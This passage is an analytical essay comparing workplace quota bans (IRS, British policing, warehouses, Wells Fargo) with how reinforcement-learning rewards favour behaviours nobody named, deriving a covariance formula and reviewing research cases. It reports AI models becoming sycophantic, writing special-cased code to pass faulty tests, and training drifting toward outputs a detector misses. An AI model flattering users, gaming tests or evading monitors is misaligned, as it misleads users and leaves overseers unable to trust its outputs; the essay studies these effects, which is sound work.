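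About half a dozen Shakopee workers told the newspaper that the speed of the job and the risk of injury were the same as before the law, or worse. They spoke at the offices of a group that campaigns for better conditions at the warehouse, so they may not be typical of the 2,500 people who work there. The injury figures are inconclusive. Between 2020 and 2024, injuries serious enough to keep someone off work became 54% less frequent, while injuries and illnesses of all kinds became 20% more frequent, but most of that period came before the law took effect in late 2023. Amazon credits the fall in serious injuries to its own spending on safety.

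The obvious measure is the number of items workers handled per hour before and after the laws. Amazon must have these figures, but nobody has published them. California workers who think a quota kept them from taking a break can ask for 90 days of their own work-speed data, and the employer has 21 days to provide it. If enough workers at one site asked and compared their data, they could work out roughly where the cut-off was.

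Until then, "pressure continues unstated" is the most likely result at these warehouses, based on evidence from the two regulators and the workers. These warehouses would be a poor test of a ban in any case, because both states let employers keep their quotas if they write them down.

### Banking

Wells Fargo chose to end its sales goals after a scandal that became public in 2016. For years the bank had pushed branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible, and some employees opened accounts customers had never asked for. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), brought charges against senior executives in January 2020. It alleged that managers checked employees' sales daily or hourly, bullied those who fell behind and fired people for missing goals they could not have met.

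Wells Fargo never allowed employees to open accounts without customers' consent. In final decisions issued in 2025, the OCC found that thousands of employees had broken the rules on sales under pressure to meet unreasonable goals. The bank had prohibited the behaviour but kept the pressure that produced it, which is roughly the opposite of a quota ban. The bank's own board investigated and identified the sales model as the root cause, and criticised the leaders who had refused to change it.

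The bank then dropped the goals, and Financial Advisor's *Wells Fargo's Stars Thrived While 5,000 Workers Got Fired* reported that it was preparing a new performance plan for branch staff. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's other post-scandal problem* described the end of the old system, which had tracked individual workers' sales and sometimes penalised those who missed their quotas. So the bank removed the target, at least one of the consequences and part of the metric.

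Flitter and Cowley (2019) interviewed 17 current and former employees and saw internal documents for *Wells Fargo Says Its Culture Has Changed. Some Employees Disagree*. The employees still described heavy pressure to get more money out of customers, and some had seen colleagues bend or break internal rules to meet ambitious performance goals. However, *For Wells Fargo, Culture Change Is A Tough Sell* (2019), in the Richmond Times-Dispatch, reported that there was no evidence that staff were still opening secret accounts, and that the bank had changed how it paid workers and added safeguards.

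The Committee for Better Banks, a group that campaigns for bank workers, claimed the same month that new incentives were replacing the old ones. Meggan Halvorson, who worked in private mortgage banking in Minneapolis, told the Portland Press Herald that the pressure was "still there". She was describing pressure to push transactions through, in a different part of the bank from the branches where the scandal began. The pressure may have moved there from the branches, or it may have always existed in mortgages and been unaffected by the end of the branch goals.

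Accounts from seventeen people and a campaign group don't show what a typical employee of a huge bank experienced. The bank's own survey was more favourable, with 72% of employees calling Wells Fargo a good place to work (Insurance Journal, 2019), though people can like their employer and still feel that they have to sell.

In 2015 Wells Fargo ranked tenth in an index of large banks by revenue per employee, and American Banker reported that it had since fallen behind. Sales per person could have fallen because the pressure eased or because customers no longer trusted the bank, and the revenue figure doesn't show which.

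Regulators remained unhappy with the bank, but mostly for reasons other than sales pressure. In March 2019 the chief executive, Tim Sloan, told Congress how much the bank had changed. The OCC responded almost immediately that it was still "disappointed" with the bank's efforts to put things right. A staff report from the House Financial Services Committee (2020) criticised the bank's board and weak controls, and was equally critical of the regulators, who had spent years sending the bank private warnings that didn't work. None of this shows whether branch managers were still asking about the previous day's sales in 2019.

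The bank therefore seems to have removed the pressure to invent accounts. Some staff still faced pressure to reach other goals, though the evidence for that is thin.

### Enforcement, audits and consequences compared

| Case | What changed | Consequences that stayed | Outside check | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax collection | Congress barred enforcement totals from evaluations and goals | Grades that a manager may privately base on the totals | An inspector general's audit every year | Pressure removed, at least from written evaluations |
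| British policing | The Home Office withdrew national targets | Local targets, rankings, inspections, elections | One review, five years later | Continues unstated, and moves in some forces |
| Warehouses | States required employers to disclose quotas | Discipline for slow work | State inspections and requests for employers' documents | Probably continues unstated; Amazon disputes it |
| Wells Fargo | The bank ended sales goals and changed pay | Other performance goals | Bank regulators, largely in private | Partly removed, partly moved |

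The tax agency has the broadest prohibition and the most regular audits, and its written evaluations give the clearest sign of improvement. Congress restricted the consequences and ordered outside audits in the same period, so we can't tell which mattered more. GAO's 1998 findings do show that the prohibition achieved less when managers only had to certify their own compliance.

Penalties vary too much to have the same effect everywhere. California's fine comes to about $2,000 for each of the nearly 3,000 affected workers. Minnesota's fine for the missing quota notice was $4,200 for the whole Shakopee site, or less than $2 per worker, which a company of Amazon's size could treat as a cost of doing business. A British chief constable who quietly kept a target broke no law. Eight former Wells Fargo executives paid the OCC a total of $43 million, but the penalties were for the years when the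 goals were in force. They might deter a future executive from setting such goals, but they give a branch manager little reason to stop hinting at them.

An inspector also has to find the quota first. In the autumn of 2022, California wrote to 1,105 warehouse employers to ask for their quotas, according to the Labor Commissioner's Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report*. Only 361 replied, so investigators began visiting the others. By late December they had made 654 visits and issued 550 demands for documents. That year the office also received 168 reports of violations, of which 93 alleged that quotas made it impossible to follow safety rules and 68 that employers had not described the quotas. A police quota law that relies on officers to complain provides none of the information that California obtained by asking every employer.

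But in all four cases, an auditor who reads only documents will miss a manager who rewards a number without writing it down. GAO avoided this problem in 1998 by surveying IRS staff, which also gave the IRS a baseline from the start of the new law that the other three cases lack. If the agency's front-line employees answered the same question today and far fewer than 75% thought that managers considered enforcement totals, that would be better evidence that section 1204 had worked than another year of clean evaluations.

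## Calculating which behaviours an AI reward favours without naming them

An auditor can only guess how much a manager's private preference for high counts changes what staff do. For an AI model, we can calculate how much the reward changes a behaviour, because the reward scores every output and training uses those scores according to a known rule. We need to know how often the model already shows the behaviour, how the scores of those outputs compare with the rest, and how strongly training favours higher-scoring outputs. The calculation doesn't depend on what the developer meant the reward to measure.

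### From a reward to a new policy

Take one prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the base policy answers it with the output y. With the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy, training maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base policy

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, averaged over the outputs of the new policy. The number β is the strength of optimization. When β is close to zero, the penalty on this distance is so heavy that the policy hardly changes, and when β is large, the reward outweighs the penalty.

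The best possible policy under this objective is

p_β(y) = p(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of e^β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 4.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that p_β alone maximises the objective. For any policy q, the objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL distance from q to p_β. That distance is zero when q is p_β and positive otherwise. Dymetman notes that control theorists knew this form long before people who train language models rediscovered it.

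Now pick any behaviour, and let f(y) be 1 if an output shows it and 0 if not. The share of outputs that show it is

F = N / Z, where N = Σ p(y) f(y) e^(βr(y)) and Z = Σ p(y) e^(βr(y))

To see how F changes as β rises, differentiate it with the quotient rule:

dF/dβ = N′/Z − (N/Z) × (Z′/Z)

Differentiating e^(βr(y)) brings down a factor of r(y), so N′/Z is the average of f × r under the current policy and Z′/Z is the average of r. N/Z is the average of f. Therefore

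dF/dβ = average of (f × r) − (average of f) × (average of r) = Cov(f, r)

This is the covariance of the behaviour and the reward. It is positive if outputs with the behaviour score higher on average than outputs without it, and negative if they score lower. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, we can also write it as

Cov(f, r) = F × (1 − F) × (mean score with the behaviour − mean score without it)

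The derivation doesn't require the reward to mention f. The equation holds even for a behaviour that nobody had thought of until after the training. The factor F × (1 − F) is largest when F is 50%, so for a given gap in scores, training has the most effect on habits that the model shows about half the time.

### A behaviour in 40% of outputs

Suppose 40% of the base policy's answers have a confident tone, and each scores 0.5 points more than an answer without one. Under the usual reward-model formula, that gap means raters would pick the confident answer 62% of the time, a fairly mild preference.

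At the start, the share rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, so increasing β by 0.1 adds about 1.2 percentage points. At β = 4, each confident answer has gained on the others by a factor of e^(4 × 0.5), or 7.39. The new share is

(0.4 × 7.39) / (0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6) = 83%

The developer doesn't want this, so she builds a detector for confident tone and subtracts 0.5 points whenever it flags an answer. If the detector catches every confident answer, the gap disappears and the share stays at 40%. But suppose it catches only half of them, perhaps because it looks for words like "definitely" and misses answers that leave out their caveats.

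| Type of answer | Share before training | Score after the penalty | Weight at β = 4 | Share at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, detected | 20% | 0 | 1 | 9% |
| Confident, missed | 20% | 0.5 | 7.39 | 65% |
| Not confident | 60% | 0 | 1 | 26% |

The share of answers the detector flags falls from 20% to 9%, while the true share of confident answers rises from 40% to 74%. A developer who relied on the detector would think that training had more than halved the behaviour. The detector caught half of the confident answers before training but catches only 12% afterwards, because training has moved the model towards the kind of confident answer that the detector misses.

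A harsher penalty hardly helps. If the developer subtracts 2 points instead of 0.5, the true share is still 71%, but the detector now flags only about one answer in 4,000.

It matters a lot that the detector keeps missing the same kind of answer. If it missed half of the confident answers at random, each would lose 0.25 points on average, and the true share of confident answers would rise only to 64%. The detector would flag half of these answers, or 32% of all answers, so the developer could see that the behaviour was becoming more common.

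A detector that works well enough under weak training pressure may also fail under stronger pressure. The next table gives the true share of confident answers with the 0.5-point penalty, again assuming that each detector has a consistent blind spot.

| Strength of optimization | No penalty | Detector catches half | Detector catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 52% | 47% | 42% |
| β = 2 | 64% | 55% | 44% |
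| β = 4 | 83% | 74% | 52% |
| β = 8 | 97% | 95% | 81% |

At β = 2 the better detector seems to have nearly solved the problem, but at β = 8 the 4% of answers it originally missed have become the majority.

### Deleting a word from the grader's instructions

Suppose an AI grader's instructions are to reward clear, confident and accurate answers, and the developer deletes "confident". The effect on the initial pressure is

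change in pressure = Cov(f, new score − old score)

Deleting the reference to a confident tone from the grader's instructions could easily leave the scores, and so the pressure, unchanged if the grader treats a confident tone as a sign of clarity, which the instructions still mention. The deletion also has no effect on the pressure if it lowers every score by the same amount, since only differences between scores matter.

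The deletion helps only if confident answers lose more points than the others. If the score gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, the share of confident answers at β = 4 is 77% instead of 83%. The developer can measure the change in the gap before training by having both versions of the grader score the same few hundred answers, since she can't work it out from reading the new instructions.

### Agreement with a user's false beliefs

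Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the covariance result for any bounded measure of behaviour and apply it to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They also give the exact change at any strength of optimization:

change in share = F₀ × (1 − F₀) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

F₀ is the share of answers that agree with the user before training. M₁ is the average of e^(βr) among those answers, and M₀ is the same average among the rest. If the base policy almost never agrees with a particular false belief, F₀ × (1 − F₀) is close to zero, so a reward that scores agreement higher will have little effect at first.

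When optimization is weak, the formula reduces to a mean-gap condition, under which sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimization, the mean gap can give the wrong direction, because e^(βr) gives so much weight to the highest scores. An example can be made by putting numbers into a construction from the paper's appendix. Suppose half of the answers agree with the user and always score 1. The other half correct the user, and 99% of these corrections score 0, while the remaining 1% are brilliant and score 3. The mean gap strongly favours agreement, and at β = 1 the share of answers that agree rises from 50% to 70%. At β = 4, however, the share falls to 3% because the brilliant corrections get most of the weight.

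The gap comes from the raters' preferences. If the reward model reproduces these perfectly, the mean gap equals the average log-odds that raters pick an agreeing answer over a correction. Simply counting how often they prefer agreement can give the wrong prediction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so badly wrong that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons overall, but their mean score is slightly lower than that of the corrections.

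To see how common a positive gap is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's previous answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for three reward models that ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

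They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Raising N increases the optimization pressure without training. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts.

Reinforcement learning seemed to have a similar effect. A model trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, was more sycophantic overall on the full set of prompts than the model it started from. A minority of prompts can raise the overall level even if the reward favours corrections on most prompts, because the size of each change depends on the size of the gap and on how undecided the model was beforehand. The comparison involves only one pair of models, and I would put more weight on the best-of-N test, which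 separates the prompts by the sign of the gap.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the 30 to 40% figure. They used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, and the instruction to support the user may also have made the answers warmer or more assertive. They did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the apparent reward for agreement may therefore be a reward for an encouraging style.

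### Selection of a behaviour and selection for it

If the reward model scores warm answers higher and those answers happen to agree with the user, does training optimize for agreement? One might object that it optimizes for warmth and that agreement is only a side effect.

Biologists face the same question about evolution. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait if individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that don't, and selection for it if having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) gives the heart as an example. Animals with hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises, so there was selection of both traits, but selection for pumping only.

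The mean gap measures selection of a behaviour, with reward in place of fitness. The objection is therefore partly right, because a positive covariance doesn't show that the reward model responds to agreement itself. But the equation for dF/dβ holds whether the reward model responds to agreement or to something correlated with it. If warm answers tend to agree with users' false beliefs, rewarding warmth will give users more false answers.

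The distinction does affect how far the behaviour can spread. The policy that sounds confident 40% of the time could instead be rewarded only for accuracy. In this version, half of its answers are accurate and score 1.2 points, and the rest score 0. Accurate answers sound confident 60% of the time and inaccurate ones 20% of the time, which gives the same 40% overall. Confident answers again score 0.5 points more on average, because more of them are accurate, and their share starts rising at the same rate of 0.12.

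But at β = 4 only 60% of answers sound confident, compared with 83% when the reward favoured the tone directly. The share can't rise any further because 99% of answers are already accurate, and 60% of accurate answers sound confident. A developer who measured only the initial gap couldn't have told the two rewards apart.

To test whether a reward favours a behaviour, a researcher can change only that behaviour and see whether the reward changes. For example, they can rewrite an answer in a more hesitant tone without changing the facts, then score both versions. The score falls by 0.5 if the reward favours confidence itself, and stays the same if it favours only accuracy. Sober proposes the same kind of experiment for hearts, which is to muffle the thumping while letting the heart pump, or stop it pumping while letting it thump, and see how well the animal does. It is hard to change only one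 thing in a text, since a more hesitant answer is often longer too.

Would this still work if every accurate answer sounded confident and no inaccurate one did? The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection can't distinguish between two traits that always occur together, so it can't select for one and not the other. Sober replied that saying a trait was selected for is a claim about causes, and that experimenters can separate causes that aren't separated in nature, for instance by disabling one of two genes that always occur together.

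Testing which of two features a reward favours is easier with a reward model than with an animal, because we can write an accurate but hesitant answer ourselves and score it. But if the model being trained never writes such an answer, accuracy and confidence will keep rising together, so we can't predict from the test whether training will separate them.

### Where the formula stops being reliable

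The formula assumes that training covers every possible output, including very rare ones. Suppose a trick appears in one answer in a million and scores 5 points more than anything else. The formula gives it a share of 99.8% at β = 4. But if training samples only 100,000 answers, the trick has about a one in ten chance of appearing at all, and training can't reinforce an answer it never samples. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about correct answers: if the base model never produces one, there is no reward signal to learn from.

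*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect automatic graders, notes that a model can't exploit a flaw in the grader if it is too weak to produce the output that triggers the flaw. This protection may disappear when the developer applies the same reward to a more capable model.

The calculation can also miss rare outputs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applied the exponential formula to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, which is a practical way to estimate the effect of a reward before training. A behaviour that appears in one answer in a million would almost certainly be missing from a sample of that size.

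The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A habit that is rewarded on one kind of prompt can therefore spread to others where the reward doesn't favour it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that applied only when the model used a "Nerdy" personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. A covariance calculated only on prompts without the personality would not have predicted this rise.

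Real training algorithms don't produce exactly the exponential form either. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models to reason, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the policy GRPO converges to has a different form. Developers could restore the exponential form by using the ordinary KL penalty and not dividing by the standard deviation.

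The division can hide how small a preference is. In a group of two answers, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores differ by 0.01 points or by 5. A developer who sees a tiny gap in the raw scores might therefore underestimate the pressure it creates.

Developers of reasoning models also often drop the KL penalty, as Liu and colleagues do, because a program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate when the model moves away from its base policy. With no penalty to balance the reward, a small gap can keep changing the policy for as long as training continues.

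Some behaviours become more common even when their covariance with the reward is zero. A random reward has no covariance with any behaviour, so by the formula it should leave every behaviour's share unchanged on average. But *Spurious Rewards* found that training Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models for mathematics, on rewards with little or no connection to the right answer, including random ones, could raise the share of answers that reasoned in computer code without running it from 65% to over 90%. The paper attributes this to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of an output, which tends to favour what the model already does often.

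Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes a model's outputs less varied under random rewards, but dispute that it explains why the models also got better at mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* treats that question as open, because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping rules. A developer studying a behaviour like reasoning in code should therefore also try training with random rewards. If the behaviour grows as much as it did with the real reward, the real reward probably isn't the cause.

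Answers can grow longer for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its words. Each word in a wrong answer of 1,000 words gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 100 words, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, although both get the same reward. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this bias has little effect in GRPO but a larger one in a variant called GSPO, where it tends to make answers shorter. In both cases, the pressure on length comes from the update rule, so a developer who examined only the reward would not find it.

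## What training and model selection have produced without being asked

Language models have picked up behaviours that nobody set as a target, including one that the developer's guidelines discouraged. Researchers have documented five of these well enough to identify the training signal. In some cases, outputs with the behaviour scored higher. In the two planned experiments, training reinforced something else, and the unrewarded behaviour appeared alongside it.

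| Behaviour | Training signal | How people found it | Did the behaviour itself earn reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | A reward model trained on preferences between answers | Researchers compared lengths before and after training | Largely yes, in the reward models of 2023 |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Several rewards, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Users complained after release | Probably |
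| Goblins in metaphors | A reward for a "nerdy" style | Complaints, then an audit of the rewards | Outputs with goblins scored higher, perhaps for their style |
| Code written to pass faulty tests | Imitation of honest solutions | A planned experiment | No |
| A favourite animal | Imitation of lists of numbers | A planned experiment | No |

### Longer answers

Early models trained with human feedback wrote much longer answers than the models they started from. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the increase in three settings with Llama-7B, a small open model, counting length in tokens (words or fragments of words). The preferences used for the reward came from human raters for general questions, upvotes for technical questions and an automatic procedure for conversations.

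A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it contains more. To separate the effect of length from other factors, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the reward rose within each bin.

| Setting | Average length before training | Average length after | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 | 230 | 2% |
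| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Conversations | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On general questions, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The technical answers were already close to the length limit, so training could not lengthen them as much.

Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and trained a model by rewarding only answers close to a set length. On general questions, an AI judge preferred this model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. AI judges may also favor long answers, so this doesn't prove that readers wanted only length.

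The preference data leaned only slightly towards longer answers, but the reward model's scores for general questions correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the data by length, the correlation fell to −0.13 and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing, so the original model had mostly learned that good answers were long.

Measures to limit response length during training helped only partly. On general questions, the ones that worked reduced the average length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, still above the original 100. Subtracting points for length made training fail in two of the three settings.

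Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, favouring concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on school maths problems. An older model, DeBERTa, chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was the wordy one, but only 50% when it was the concise one. All four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, AllenAI-Llama-8B, scored 81% when it was concise and 56% when it was wordy. A developer who used AllenAI-Llama-8B to train a maths model might end up with a model that gives answers that are too short.

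Length is still a common problem elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects the optimization pressure. In a police department, this would be displacement.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that it flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", to which the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

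OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose it scores agreement with a user's mistake 0.3 points lower than a correction, while the thumbs reward scores agreement 0.5 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs have 20%, agreement scores lower overall:

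0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.14

If the thumbs get 40% of the weight, the gap becomes slightly positive:

0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02

By the covariance result, training would now make agreement more common, although both rewards still score every answer as they did before.

OpenAI has not published a measurement of how much sycophancy rose. Its guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but its pre-release checks did not test for it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other evaluations looked good and users in a trial had liked it.

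OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs reward. The thumbs reward may also have been only part of the cause. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that the company had just restored, which predated the thumbs reward.

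### Goblins

The goblin case has better numbers. In November 2025 users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. It doesn't give the rates before the launch, so "goblin" could still have been rare after the rise.

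The next clue came with GPT-5.4, when the company found that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness could explain some of the difference.

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The word "goblin" may not have caused the higher scores, because the outputs that used it may also have been more playful in other ways.

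Mentions of goblins fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Its training data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but "frog" seems not to have been one, since most of the model's uses of it were legitimate.

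### Reward hacking after training on honest solutions

In the GPT-4o and goblin cases, the reward gave some outputs more points than the developer would have wanted. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, by Azarbal and colleagues, examines whether a model can learn to cheat even if every output it trains on is honest. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini and programming problems that each came with one faulty test. For example, a test might say that the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 is 20. An honest program returns 0 and fails the test, while a hack adds a special case that returns 20.

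The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, which it did 28% of the time. From ten attempts at each problem, they kept honest solutions, then removed any remaining hacks with an AI judge and by hand, leaving 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further to reproduce these examples, with the original instruction removed.

The model then hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in during training, hacking fell, as expected from practice on honest solutions. Removing the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the instruction left in. However, one commenter on the post objected that the model trained only on hacks had learned to hack when told to, and so was a poor baseline for unprompted hacking.

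The most likely explanation is that the examples included the model's reasoning as well as its program. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered adding a special case for the faulty test but then wrote the correct program. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce all of this text, so it may have learned to think about the tests even from examples in which it wrote a correct program. Training on the programs alone would test this explanation, but Azarbal and colleagues had not done so.

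The effect also depends on the model. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. For these two, practice on honest solutions probably mattered more than extra reasoning about tests. Azarbal and colleagues think their method is almost certainly not why leading models hack their rewards today.

### A favourite animal learned from numbers

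Filtering the reasoning might not be enough either. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. Some students then answer "cat" far more often than before fine-tuning.

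In Nief and colleagues' own experiments, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, and in up to 50.4% afterward. The figure reached 97.9% with a different system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation).

The student is trained only to predict the teacher's numbers, but the parameter changes that improve those predictions also make it prefer wolves. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) suggests that this happens through accidental connections in the parameters. Telling a model to love wolves slightly changes which numbers it produces, for no meaningful reason. A student that starts from the same parameters has the same accidental connections, so learning the numbers also pushes it towards wolves. Supporting this, adding random noise to the parameters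 shared by teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Shuffling the numbers within each list eliminates the effect.

A developer couldn't find this pressure by checking the training outputs for the behaviour. There are no wolves in the lists of numbers, so the covariance between mentions of wolves and the training signal is exactly zero in the training data.

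Often the trait doesn't spread at all. Nief and colleagues found no transfer for dolphins, or when they trained all of the student's parameters. The transfer they did find used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and the effect was weak if that set was too small or too large. It also mostly disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training. In one combination, the wolf-trained student mentioned wolves in at most 1% of its answers, well below its rate before training.

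But a negative result under one method doesn't rule out the trait under another. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists and tuned the training settings for each model and type of teacher, and they raised the preference for the target animal to almost 100% in a version of the same model. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) could recover the teacher's preference from the numbers even when the student hadn't acquired it. The student then showed the preference when they changed how they trained it, for instance by adding meaningless tokens to its system prompt.

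### Picking the best of ten models

A developer can also keep a metric out of the reward and still use it to decide which model to release. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a chatbot whose scores on some usage measure follow a bell curve. On average, the best of the ten lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If a behaviour has a correlation of 0.5 with the measure, choosing the top scorer also raises the behaviour by

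0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 standard deviations

The chosen version would show more of the behaviour than about 78% of versions made the same way. Choosing from more candidates would increase the behaviour further, but slowly.

| Candidates | Rise in the metric (standard deviations) | Rise in a behaviour correlated at 0.5 | Rise in a behaviour correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
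| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |

The effect on users depends on how much the candidates differ. If they flatter the user in 20% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the winner among ten candidates will do so in about 21.5%. With a standard deviation of 8 points, that rises to about 26%.

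Chance variation in the scores weakens the effect. If chance accounts for half of the variance in the ten scores, a correlation of 0.5 with the true score falls to 0.35 with the measured score, and the behaviour rises by 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.77. Chance also inflates the winner's score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrected the rankings of 14 AI benchmarks for this inflation and found that the top score was overstated by more than 1 percentage point in seven of them.

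### Private variants on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score and leaderboard rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate vision leaderboard. Google tested 10. A developer could see all its variants' scores and make only the best variant public.

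The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this disappears as new votes come in.

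A real test by Singh and colleagues gives a rough check. They entered the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high by luck alone. Arena's lower estimate is plausible for models with more votes, and Arena is right that later votes remove this kind of error.

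Choosing the top-scoring variant changes how the released model behaves only if the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may also be luck, since the margins of error overlap slightly. Arena argues that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. That follows only if the models voters prefer are better. If voters tend to choose flattering answers, a developer who releases the top scorer releases a more flattering model.

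Singh and colleagues documented selection on a metric, but they measured scores rather than habits, so we don't know which unnamed behaviours that selection favoured.

### Usage measures at OpenAI

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It said it also pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

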